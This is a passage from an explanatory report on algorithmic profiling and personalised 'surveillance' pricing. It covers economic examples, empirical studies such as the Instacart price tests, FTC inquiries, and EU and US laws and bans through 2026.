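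Barocas also helped to organise the field. He and Hardt, a co-author of *Fairness Through Awareness*, ran a 2014 workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, according to Microsoft's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*. Barocas, who knew Gandy's work well, was thus helping to set the agenda for people who mostly came from outside his discipline.

In 2013, Dwork and Mulligan took the phrase "cumulative disadvantage" from Gandy's 2010 article and quoted his warning that automated systems might reduce the effect of biased individuals but normalise "the far more massive impacts of system-level biases and blind spots". Hoffmann also cites him as an early critic of systems built to sort people. Virgilio lists Simone Browne, Virginia Eubanks and Safiya Noble among scholars who have drawn on his work to study how technology reproduces older disadvantages.

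The formulas have a different origin. *Fairness Through Awareness* begins with a company using PRIZM segments to choose credit offers, but it took this example from a newspaper and doesn't cite Gandy. Its central condition generalises differential privacy, a method Dwork had helped to invent for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Differential privacy requires that the published result hardly change when one person's record does, and the fairness condition likewise requires that the decision hardly change between two similar people. The later proofs about error rates came from the argument over COMPAS.

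Other work resembles Gandy's without clear evidence of his influence. Wachter's groups closely resemble those in Gandy's 1995 account of "categorical vulnerability", but two people studying the same industry could arrive at that idea independently. Narayanan's chapter is closer to Gandy's politics than anything else in this literature in its attention to institutions, low-paid workers and the limits of technical fixes, but its bibliography doesn't include Gandy.

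## Prices set from personal data, 2000 to 2026

Most fairness tests that computer scientists have proposed deal with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. A shop will usually sell to anyone who can pay, but it can charge some customers more than others. Since 2000, reporters, academics and regulators have looked for companies that use personal data to do this. They have often found that people saw different prices for the same thing, but have had more trouble showing that personal data caused the difference. Evidence that a protected group paid more is even rarer.

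### Personalised and dynamic prices

Personalised pricing means setting a person's price or discount from data about that person. Critics and several laws call it surveillance pricing. Dynamic pricing means changing a price over time as demand or supply changes, but everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price. An airline that raises its fares as a flight fills up is using dynamic pricing. It would be using personalised pricing if it charged one passenger more because it predicted from her past bookings that she would pay more.

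Two people who see different fares ten minutes apart can't tell whether the fare changed for everyone or was set for each of them. The digital price labels spreading through American supermarkets add to the confusion because they let a shop change a price instantly, but everyone in the aisle sees the same price. To charge two people in the same aisle different prices, a shop needs something more personal, such as a coupon in an app.

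Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price?*, set out what a seller needs in order to charge people different prices for the same product. It must be able to tell customers apart and have enough market power to charge more than its costs. Resale between customers must also be hard, or those who got the low price could supply everyone else. Their definition excludes price differences that reflect differences in cost, so a shop that charges more for delivery to a remote island isn't practising price discrimination.

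### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a shop sells an item that costs it $2. Of its customers, 100 would pay up to $10 and 60 would pay up to $6. If the shop can set only one price, it makes the most profit at $10, earning $800 from 100 buyers. At $6 it would sell to all 160 but earn only $640, so the 60 go without. With personal prices, the shop can charge those 60 customers $6 and still charge the others $10.

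Suppose 100 customers would pay up to $10 for an item and another 200 would pay up to $6. The shop's best single price is $6, which saves each customer in the first group $4. With personal prices, the shop charges the first group $10, so they lose that saving, and the shop sells no more items than before.

| | 60 customers would pay $6 | 200 customers would pay $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $10 | $6 |
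| Profit at that price | $800 | $1,200 |
| Profit with personal prices | $1,040 | $1,600 |
| Extra items sold | 60 | 0 |
| Loss to the 100 who would pay $10 | $0 | $400 |

Even the 60 extra buyers in the first case may not be better off. The Sling, a website on economics and competition policy, points out that someone who would pay at most $6, and pays $6, gains nothing from the purchase. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, answers that shops don't know anyone's exact limit, so many charge less than their best guess to avoid losing the sale. If the shop charged these customers $5, each would gain a dollar and the shop would still make an extra $180. CCIA's assumption about what shops know is more realistic, but the better a shop's data gets, the closer the shop can price to each customer's limit without losing the sale.

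Poor data also limits what the shop can earn. Suppose the shop in the second case puts 10 percent of each group in the wrong category. Ten customers who would have paid $10 get the item for $6, and 20 who would have paid $6 see a price of $10 and leave. Profit falls from $1,600 to $1,480. If the shop misclassified a third of each group, it would earn no more than by charging everyone $6. Data brokers' labels are often that inaccurate. FTC staff found that companies using pricing tools often supply their own customer records.

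Competition can make personal prices benefit a customer, but only if she has a second shop within reach. Suppose a second shop also pays $2 for the item, and a customer of the first shop would spend an extra $2 on travel to get there. If the second shop can make her a personal offer, it will go almost as low as $2 to win her, so the nearer shop can't charge her much more than $4. If the second shop had to charge everyone the same price, it would have to give its existing customers the same discount, so it would have less reason to compete for her. In a 1988 model by the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, customers can be better off with personal prices for this reason.

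### Willingness to pay is not wealth

CCIA also argues that personal prices can reduce inequality, since the most price-sensitive customers are often poor. This is true of many purchases, but what someone will pay a particular shop also depends on how badly they need the product and where else they could get it.

Suppose a warehouse store sells a pack of nappies for $6. A parent with a car won't pay the corner shop more than that for the same pack. A parent without a car would spend $4 on bus fares to the warehouse store and back, so she will pay the corner shop up to $10. Their babies need the same nappies, and the parent who would pay more probably has less money.

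A pricing program can predict that someone will pay more without determining why. In one of the FTC staff's hypothetical examples, a shopper who chooses fast delivery for infant formula may be a rushed parent who is less likely to mind the price. In another, a health-supplies company advertises stress-relief supplements to customers whose area is flooding. Bartlett and colleagues suggested a similar reason for the higher mortgage rates that some Black and Latino borrowers paid.

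So the $400 in the second case could come from rich customers or from people with no other shop nearby. The arithmetic is the same either way, but Gandy would object much more strongly if it came from people with no other shop.

### Tests on employers and taxi passengers

Few companies have let researchers try personal prices on real customers and publish the results. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports one such experiment at ZipRecruiter, a job-advertising website that had been charging employers $99 a month. The researchers quoted new business customers random prices and recorded who signed up. They used the results to build a model that estimated how each customer would respond to a price, based on facts such as the size of the business. They then tested the model's recommended prices on a new group of customers.

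The model's best single price was $327, which would raise profit by 55 percent. Personal prices would raise it by another 19 percent. Compared with the $327 price, they would leave customers as a whole worse off, but more than 60 percent of customers would gain. The businesses that got lower prices tended to be smaller, with about 10 employees compared with 20 for those that paid more.

This is good evidence that personal prices can favour weaker buyers. But the buyers were businesses, and the gains depend on the comparison with $327. A small firm that paid $200 would count as a winner, although it would have paid $99 before the experiment. The comparison is fair only if ZipRecruiter would otherwise have charged everyone $327, but it raised its price to $249 instead.

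Dubé and Misra also found that, in some of their simulations, barring the company from using certain facts left customers even worse off than full personalisation did. In the first example, a shop that can't recognise the 60 customers charges them $10, which shows how this might happen.

A study of taxi rides in Prague suggests that personal data may matter less than who sets the price. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises the study, in which Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues used 1.9 million ride requests on the platform Liftago. Drivers bid for each passenger by offering a price and a waiting time, and the passenger picks an offer. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each passenger cared about money and time. They then simulated what would happen if the platform set the prices.

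| Simulated change | Platform's profit | Passengers' total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| From drivers' bids to a price set by the platform, the same for any passenger | Nearly triples | Falls by about a third |
| From that price to personal prices | Rises by about 8% | Falls by 2 to 3% |

Passengers lost far more when the platform took over pricing than when it began to use their data. About 62.5 percent of them did better with personal prices than with the platform's uniform ones, but those who cared least about price and waiting lost roughly half their benefit.

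The researchers suggest that a platform could instead charge everyone more for a quicker pickup, without using anyone's history. This would protect passengers' privacy, but it would raise the platform's profit by less than 1 percent, compared with 8 percent for full personalisation, so a platform that is allowed to use the data has little reason to choose this option.

In both studies, most customers gain from personal prices, but the rest lose more in total than those customers gain. Whether this is a good exchange depends on who loses. A passenger who will pay extra for a quick taxi may be a lawyer on expenses or a nurse late for a shift.

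### Requiring equal prices for men and women

A law could let sellers set personal prices but forbid them to treat protected groups differently. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, worked out how a monopolist would respond to such a law. Under the rule they study, men and women who cost the same to serve must face the same prices in the same proportions. This is a version of statistical parity applied to prices instead of approvals.

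Suppose the item still costs $2. Two women would pay up to $3 and $5, and two men would pay up to $6 and $10. This is what a seller who knows everyone's limit would charge:

| | Woman, limit $3 | Woman, limit $5 | Man, limit $6 | Man, limit $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $3 | $5 | $6 | $10 |
| Same prices for each sex | $10, doesn't buy | $5 | $5 | $10 |

Under the rule, the seller offers each sex one price of $5 and one of $10, so a regulator who compared the prices would find nothing wrong. But one woman can no longer afford the item, and the only person who saves money is a man. The seller's profit falls only from $16 to $14.

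Strack and Yang show that the outcome depends on how large the groups are and what their members would pay, and that either group can gain from the rule. They also examined a stricter rule, under which men and women must be equally likely to buy and must pay the same prices when they do. In the example, the seller would charge one man and one woman $3 and the other two $5. Both women would pay their limit, while the men would save $8 between them. In the general model, the stricter rule leaves the group with the lower limits worse off than the first rule does.

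An equality law would be perverse if it gave most of its benefit to people who pay more because they are rich. But Strack and Yang point out that the group willing to pay more could also be the one with worse alternatives, like the parent without a car, and then the stricter rule helps the people it should. A regulator would need to know which situation it faced before choosing a rule, and it couldn't learn this from prices alone.

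### From Amazon's DVDs to online tutoring, 2000 to 2015

If two people see different prices at the same moment, that shows only that the price varies. To show that the company used personal data, an investigator has to change one fact about a customer, keep everything else the same and see whether the price changes. To show that a protected group pays more, the investigator also has to find out which groups get the higher prices.

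Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that in 2000 a regular Amazon customer deleted the cookies on his computer and saw the price of a DVD fall. The case led people to think Amazon charged existing customers more than new ones. Amazon said it had only been testing random discounts. It refunded customers who had paid more than the average, and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, promised never to test prices based on customer demographics.

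The customer's discovery shows that Amazon's prices varied, but not that Amazon set them using what it knew about him. If Amazon assigned discounts at random and used a cookie to remember them, deleting the cookie could have given him another chance at a lower price. Nobody showed that any protected group had paid more.

The Wall Street Journal found stronger evidence in 2012. The office-supplies chain Staples used internet addresses to estimate where visitors to its website lived, and showed different prices in different areas for reasons unrelated to shipping. People who lived near a rival's shop tended to get lower prices. So did people in higher-income areas, which Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume was unintended.

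The only data Staples used about its visitors was their approximate location, so everyone in an area saw the same price. As with nappies at a corner shop, people with fewer shops nearby paid more. Low income is not a protected characteristic in American discrimination law, so these price differences were not evidence of harm to a protected group.

Aniko Hannak and colleagues ran controlled tests of shopping and travel websites in 2014. They made identical searches at the same time to see how much the results varied by chance, then changed one feature of the user at a time. Some sites gave lower prices to people who had logged in or were using a mobile device. Some travel sites also placed more expensive hotels higher in the results for certain users. The tests showed that sites used information about the customer, although being logged in reveals little about a person. The researchers did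 not compare prices by race or sex.

A 2014 study by Thomas Vissers and colleagues found no evidence for the common belief that airlines raise a fare when someone searches for it repeatedly.

The clearest early evidence that a protected group was offered higher prices came from ProPublica in 2015. The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online tutoring package, depending on the customer's ZIP code. ProPublica found that Asian Americans were almost twice as likely as other people to be offered a higher price. The company said it set prices by region according to its costs and the competition, and that any effect on Asian customers was incidental.

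The Princeton Review's prices showed a racial disparity, but the disparity is not evidence that the company knew or cared about anyone's race. It set prices by ZIP code, so a white customer and an Asian customer in the same ZIP code would have seen the same price. Amoco also used where people lived to rate their credit in the 1970s.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found in 2025

Outside tests can't show how a company arrived at a price, but the FTC can order companies to hand over documents. Its staff published their early findings in January 2025. The six suppliers of pricing tools they studied had at least 250 clients between them, including grocery, clothing and hardware shops. Some tools set prices for whole groups of stores, while others could produce a discount or price for one person. Multiple suppliers said their tools raised clients' profit margins by 1 to 4 percent.

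Some of the tools changed the order in which people saw products rather than the prices. In a hypothetical example, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of her search results. She may spend more than another customer even though each thermometer costs them both the same, so a study that compares only prices would not detect the difference.

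The findings show that companies could buy such tools, some of which used detailed data about individuals. They don't show that any particular shop charged two customers different prices, or that a protected group paid more. The staff described possible uses and said they were still studying the effects on prices. Some suppliers objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices.

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican member of the commission, voted against publication. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, complained of "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings" and accused the Democratic majority of rushing to publish before Donald Trump took office. His description of the evidence is fair, though confidentiality rules prevented the staff from publishing what individual companies had told them. Ferguson, who later became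 chairman, has also said that the FTC should have asked retailers directly instead of focusing on their suppliers, according to Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal*.

### The Instacart tests

In September 2025 volunteers across the United States opened the grocery app Instacart at the same time, chose the same shop and put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports the results from three Safeway shops and two Target shops. Groundwork, a left-leaning economic policy group, ran the study with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union.

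About 74 percent of the products had more than one price. On average, their highest price was 13 percent above their lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost some people $114.34 and others $123.93.

Some shoppers saw the same price but a different discount. A box of crackers cost everyone $3.99 at the Seattle shop, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93 for some people and $6.69 for others.

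This is strong evidence that prices varied between shoppers. Everyone was shopping at the same time, so dynamic pricing can't explain the differences. The volunteers were not representative of American shoppers, and the researchers could use only 193 of the 437 submissions, but neither problem would create different prices for the same eggs.

The study did not show that Instacart used personal data to set the prices. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart and found no meaningful differences. Instacart said it had assigned customers to the price tests at random. The study included only 193 people, so it could have missed a small difference between groups, but its results fit Instacart's explanation.

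The study's best-known figure is less convincing. Groundwork applied the average gap of about 7 percent between baskets to a year's groceries and calculated that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the more expensive basket. If Instacart assigned people at random in short tests, as it said, most families would pay more in some weeks and less in others.

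Random tests can still be a step towards personal prices. Dubé and Misra first quoted ZipRecruiter's customers random prices, then used the responses to train a model to predict who would accept a high one. But a shop can instead use such results just to find the best single price for everyone. Instacart advertised its pricing software to retailers by saying that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." The volunteers' screenshots could not show what retailers did with the results.

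Instacart ended its random price tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the study came out. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that it would still let retailers and food brands test different promotions and discounts. Instacart had told the researchers that brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on such offers, so personal data could still affect what people pay.

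### What companies denied in 2026

By autumn 2026 several large companies were promising not to set prices from personal data, and in October the FTC ordered some of them to explain their methods. Delta Air Lines told Durbin that it had never used, tested or planned any fare product that "targets customers with individualized offers based on personal data". JetBlue said its fares depended on demand and available seats, and that it didn't use personal information or web-browsing history to set individual prices.

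Walmart's promise went further. *Walmart says it's not using personal information to set prices* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that its chief executive, John Furner, said the company did not and would not set prices by a customer's income, shopping history or willingness to pay. He also ruled out dynamic pricing by time of day. This addressed a more immediate worry, because Walmart was already using digital price labels in 2,300 stores. Furner added that Walmart's AI shopping assistant, Sparky, would not raise a customer's price or hide cheaper products that met the customer's needs.

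According to Durbin, Target said that it didn't use personal data to charge people more for who they were, where they lived or when they shopped. Target's statement covers only increases, unlike Walmart's promise. Kroger similarly said that it personalised discounts but never the underlying prices. Both statements allow two customers to pay different amounts for the same basket. A shop that charges everyone $10 and sends some customers a $4 coupon is in effect charging those customers $6.

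A shop's promise also may not cover the prices customers see for its goods elsewhere. Target told Groundwork that it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, which it had been varying in tests. People could therefore see five different totals for the same basket of Target's goods even if Target had kept every promise it made.

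Nobody has shown that these denials are false. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), retail analyst Neil Saunders said he thought personal pricing was becoming more common but was not widespread among mainstream retailers. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. Outside testing can prove that a company uses personal prices, since one case is enough, but it can't prove that the company never does.

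### Why people object, and why Gandy did

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed more than 1,200 Dutch adults in April 2016 about web shops that charge people different prices for the same product. More than 80 percent considered the practice unfair and unacceptable, and more than 72 percent wanted a ban. In the 2005 survey by Turow and his colleagues, 87 percent of American respondents disagreed that it was fine for an online shop to charge people different prices during the same hour.

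Most of the Dutch respondents said they had never experienced the practice, so most were judging it without having knowingly encountered it. The wording of the question made some difference, but about 65 percent still found the practice unacceptable when it was described as a discount based on a person's online behaviour. It hardly mattered whether the respondent or someone else would get the discount, which suggests that people weren't simply worried about the prices they paid themselves.

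In a second survey that November, the researchers asked about 15 practices. They scored each one by taking the share of people who found it clearly acceptable and subtracting the share who found it clearly unacceptable. Discounts for supermarket loyalty-card holders scored highest, at plus 32 percentage points. A hotel website charging Apple users more scored lowest, at minus 75.

People pay different prices under both practices. But anyone can ask for a loyalty card and knows that it brings a discount, whereas the hotel website makes guesses about its customers without telling them. Respondents may also not have thought about what the card records. Loyalty programmes hold some of the most detailed purchase histories that shops have, and a card that people accept for its standard discount can later be used to give each of them a different discount.

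Many people seem to think a listed price should be the same for everyone. Ferguson, now chairman, made this argument in an FTC press release quoted by Fortune (2026), saying that shoppers expect a listed price to be the one everybody else sees. Saunders thinks shoppers accept changing prices more readily for flights and taxis than for groceries because seats and cars can run out.

Gandy objected to profiling because the same groups keep losing, not because people pay different prices. When the shop charges everyone $10, the 60 customers with the least to spend go without. Most survey respondents would be satisfied with that single price and would call the personal price of $6 unfair. But if those customers are poor, Gandy's concern for inequality gives him a reason to prefer the personal price.

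They also disagree about the hotel website. If people who own Apple computers are richer on average, charging them more doesn't add to the disadvantages that worried Gandy, yet this was the least popular practice in the survey. Prices like Staples's would trouble him more, because people in poorer areas tended to pay extra.

Gandy and the public agree most about secrecy. Almost 80 percent of the Dutch respondents wanted web shops to be required to tell customers when prices differed, and respondents worried somewhat more about failing to notice a changed price than about paying more than others. Gandy had long argued that people can't contest a category they don't know they are in. Someone shopping alone on a phone sees one price and can't easily find out what anyone else would be charged.

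## Laws on profiling and personalised prices, 2018 to 2026

Most people in the Dutch survey wanted web shops to disclose personalised prices, and most also wanted a ban. Lawmakers have since adopted both measures. The European Union has required disclosure since 2022 and New York State since 2025. In 2026, three American states and Seattle passed bans, mostly for groceries. Older data protection and discrimination laws also apply to profiling, including in lending and insurance, where a low rank usually costs people more than it does at a supermarket.

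### Automated decisions under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation took effect on 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. The person can then usually ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

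Salem's grocery coupons would probably be too minor for Article 22 to apply. The guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators adopted in 2018 exclude most targeted advertising, but include personal prices so high that they effectively prevent someone from buying. The guidelines also describe a card company that cuts a customer's credit limit because of how other people who live in the same area and use the same shops have behaved. This is statistical discrimination, and Article 22 can apply to it even if no protected group is affected.

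In Europe, anyone can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. Someone in Salem's position there could use this right to get rid of the "non-loyal" label, but would presumably also lose the personal discounts.

In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a loan to a German applicant after getting a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. Credit bureaus had argued that Article 22 didn't apply to them because they only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. Under that reading, the applicant could have asked the bank for an explanation it didn't have, and SCHUFA, which had one, would not have had to provide it.

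On the same day, the court ruled that a credit bureau can't keep records of people's discharge from their debts in bankruptcy for longer than the public register does. SCHUFA had kept them for three years, although the register deleted them after six months. Deleting the records reduces cumulative disadvantage more than an explanation could, because later lenders no longer see them.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which data the check had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must let a regulator or court decide how much to reveal. The court also suggested that showing how different facts would have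 changed the result might be enough.

On the invented scorecard from earlier, a tenant who had just changed jobs scored 580 and missed the cut-off of 588. Her lender could usefully tell her that after a year in the job she would score 600 and get the loan. An explanation is less useful to the applicant with a signal of 700 whose prediction fell to 650 because of their group. They would learn that someone in the other group with the same signal would have got 675, but data protection law alone would not make the firm change its formula.

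### Social scoring and credit scoring under the EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring, by companies as well as governments. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

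In guidelines published that month, the European Commission gave the example of a life insurer that sets premiums using bank data on spending unrelated to eligibility for the insurance. It also gave examples of scoring that remains legal, such as an online shop that offers faster refunds to customers who buy a lot and return little, so Best Buy's "angels" could keep their privileges.

The ban applies whether or not a person belongs to a protected group, so it could in principle help Tavani's executive, whom a lender judged by a pattern in other people's bankruptcies. But much depends on how courts interpret "unrelated". A lender could argue that any fact that predicts repayment is related to lending. If courts accepted that, the first part of the ban would stop little except scores that don't predict repayment.

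The act permits most credit scoring but classes it as high-risk, along with the pricing of life and health insurance. The developer of a high-risk system must examine its data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before using the system, a lender must identify the groups it is likely to affect, including any that discrimination law doesn't protect, and the harm it might do them. Under strict conditions, developers can also use sensitive data such as race to look for bias. This partly resolves the conflict that Dwork and Mulligan described between protecting privacy and checking for bias.

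These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's institutions agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Car insurance and shop prices are not on the high-risk list.

### Deletion and opt-out rights in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many data brokers as credit bureaus, which would have given people a right to see and dispute the data that brokers held about them. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

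States have gone further. Salem got his file under Oregon's privacy law. Minnesota's law, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of profiling in important decisions such as lending, and learn what they could have done to get a different result. From January 2027, California will require businesses to give notice before they use automated technology to make decisions about loans, housing, jobs, education or health care, and in some cases to let people opt out. These rules don't cover grocery discounts or advertising.

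California also has the strongest rule on data brokers. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use a single request to tell every registered broker to delete their data. Brokers had to start collecting these requests on 1 August and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. They face a penalty of $200 a day for each request they ignore. The rule doesn't cover data that a company gets directly from its own customers, so Kroger could keep its purchase records. It also doesn't cover most data regulated by the credit-reporting act.

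Deletion is a good remedy for someone on a list of gullible pensioners, but it may not help a person whom companies judge by a group average. In Aigner and Cain's model, a firm with less reliable information about someone gives more weight to their group. If a careful household in a poor area has its records deleted, a company could be left with little information about it except the area. The company can also keep using data on similar people who never asked for deletion.

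### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A regulator can enforce all these rights without checking whether one group does worse than another. That question belongs to discrimination law, and American federal agencies have been moving away from it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to stop using disparate impact, the legal test based on such unequal outcomes, wherever the law allowed. That December the Justice Department removed the test from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

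The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then changed its credit rules in 2026, and a lawsuit filed on 29 October challenges the change. Under the new rules, lenders still can't treat applicants differently because of race, or choose a neutral-looking factor to do so. But the bureau no longer considers it a violation if a lender using a score refuses Black applicants more often without intending to.

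The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act permits disparate-impact claims, so a person refused a mortgage can still bring one regardless of the bureau's rules. Claims over credit cards and car loans depend on the credit-discrimination statute, and it is disputed whether that statute permits disparate-impact claims.

Some states have adopted their own protections. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover both automated and human decisions. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex and other listed traits, and requires them to test for such discrimination.

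In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. Earnest's model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, and the attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The factor penalised every applicant from a college with a high default rate, including white graduates with perfect records, who had no race claim of their own.

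European law extends protection from ethnic discrimination to people who live or study alongside a protected group. This follows from a 2015 Court of Justice ruling on a Bulgarian shopkeeper whose electricity company had put the meters in her mostly Roma district too high on the poles to read. She was not Roma, but the court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered from the same measure. Someone must still connect the measure with the protected group. A white woman who sued Amoco in the United States over its ZIP code ratings had lost on different grounds, because she couldn't show that the ratings hurt Black applicants more. EU-wide discrimination rules for shops and lenders also cover only race and sex, though many member states protect more groups.

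### Telling customers that a price is personal

Since 28 May 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell customers, before they buy, if an automated system personalised the price. Sellers don't have to reveal which data they used or what anyone else would pay. The rule doesn't cover dynamic pricing that uses no personal data.

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. A business must state next to the price, in capital letters, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* explains that the state attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation without proving that it harmed anyone. The act exempts insurers and many financial companies.

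The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued before the act took effect, arguing that forcing shops to display the notice violated their freedom of speech. A federal district court upheld the act, according to *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Takes Effect* (2025). American courts generally allow the government to require factual, uncontroversial statements in commerce, and the notice is true of any price the act covers. The retailers' better point is that people may take the notice as a warning even when the personal price is a discount.

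Bans are probably less vulnerable to this objection than notices. In a 2017 case about credit card surcharges, the Supreme Court treated laws on what a shop charges as ordinary economic regulation, and laws on how it describes its prices as regulation of speech.

*New York City Wants to End Surveillance Pricing* (The American Prospect, 2026) argues that the state's notices show the practice is "everywhere" and that disclosure has done nothing to curtail it. The first claim goes too far, because a shop has to post the same notice whether it used personal data to raise a price or to cut one. The second is plausible. A shopper who sees the notice beside a $10 item doesn't learn that the next customer can have it for $6. She can try another shop if there is one nearby, but the parent without a car who buys nappies at the corner shop would still pay the $10.

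On 19 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement that would require sellers to disclose more about personalised prices. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) summarises the draft. The agency admits that it can't ban personalised pricing in general, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It reasons that shoppers who see a price expect everyone else at the same place and time to see it too, so a seller that personalises prices should clearly disclose that it does so, on what basis and with what kind of data. Under the draft, it would probably be enough for a shop to tell a customer that it used her earlier purchases through the same account to estimate what she would pay. She could then correct a mistake or avoid the personal price, perhaps by not logging in.

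The draft also treats secretly collecting or using personal data for pricing as a possible violation in itself. It gives insurance as an example of acceptable practice, where a company discloses that it bases prices on the customer's own behaviour and risk. Gandy objected to pricing by risk because he thought it punished people for bad luck. The FTC objects to surprise, so a fully disclosed price could satisfy the agency even if poor customers always paid more. Comments on the draft closed on 18 September.

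On 28 October the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies to give it detailed information about how they use personal data to charge some customers more and pay some workers less. Its announcement describes them as major airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, also names Walmart and Target among the recipients. In the orders, the FTC doesn't accuse any of the nine of breaking the law.

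### The bans of 2026

American state legislators introduced two bills on surveillance pricing in 2024, 13 in 2025 and more than 40 in 2026, according to Consumer Reports (2026). Maryland was the first state to pass a ban, followed by Connecticut and New Jersey. Colorado's legislature passed one too, but the governor vetoed it.

New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed her state's law on 23 July, as ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) reported. The law bars food shops and grocery delivery platforms from using personal data to charge shoppers different prices for the same food, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Jersey poised to become second state to ban surveillance pricing*. Customers can sue under it. Forkast, a news site, reports possible penalties of $50,000 per violation and triple damages for customers who win.

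Seattle's mayor signed the first city ban on surveillance pricing in October. The version before the council in August covered only grocers, in their shops and online, according to GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores*.

New York's bills cover much more than food. The state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June, and the city council passed its own bill on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. The city's bill, summarised in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), would forbid businesses from using algorithms and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing, with exemptions for some regulated activities.

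| Ban | Who must comply | Highest penalty per violation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery services | $10,000, then $25,000 for repeats | In force since 1 October |
| New Jersey | Food shops and grocery delivery platforms | $50,000 | Signed on 23 July |
| New York State | Sellers in shops and online, with exceptions | $10,000, then $25,000 for repeats | Passed in June, still unsigned on 13 November |
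| New York City | Any business, with exceptions | $1,000 | Passed on 12 November, still unsigned on 4 December |

Retail Insight Network's *New York outlaw personalised pricing* describes the penalties in the state's bill and reports that the bill would also forbid companies to collect or sell personal data for personalised pricing. The ban would start 180 days after the bill became law.

New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, supports the city's bill. The Chief's *Council bans companies from pricing based on personal data* (2026) reported the day after the vote that he had not said whether he would sign it. The bill becomes law without his signature unless he vetoes it within 30 days.

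Governor Kathy Hochul's position on the state bill is less clear. Advocates told Smalley that she might sign it but weaken it. She can't rewrite a bill by herself. According to *Full list* (Clark, 2026), she usually gets changes by approving a bill in exchange for a promise from lawmakers to pass them the following year, and she made such deals on at least five of the 61 bills she dealt with in November.

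A narrower New York bill would have applied to supermarkets and pharmacies and also banned digital price labels. The state senate passed it by 50 votes to 10, but the Assembly never voted on it. Its sponsor plans to try again in 2027, according to *New York grocery pricing bill faces renewed push after stalling in Assembly* (2026).

### Which discounts survive

Every ban has to account for coupons, which let a shop charge two prices for the same item. Maryland exempts loyalty programmes and promotions. New York City exempts "bona fide" discounts, including loyalty programmes, two-for-one offers and reductions for students and veterans. New York State has similar exemptions, but Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) lists several conditions. The shop must disclose who qualifies for the discount, offer it to all of them on the same terms, and not use personal data to change the pre-discount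 price.

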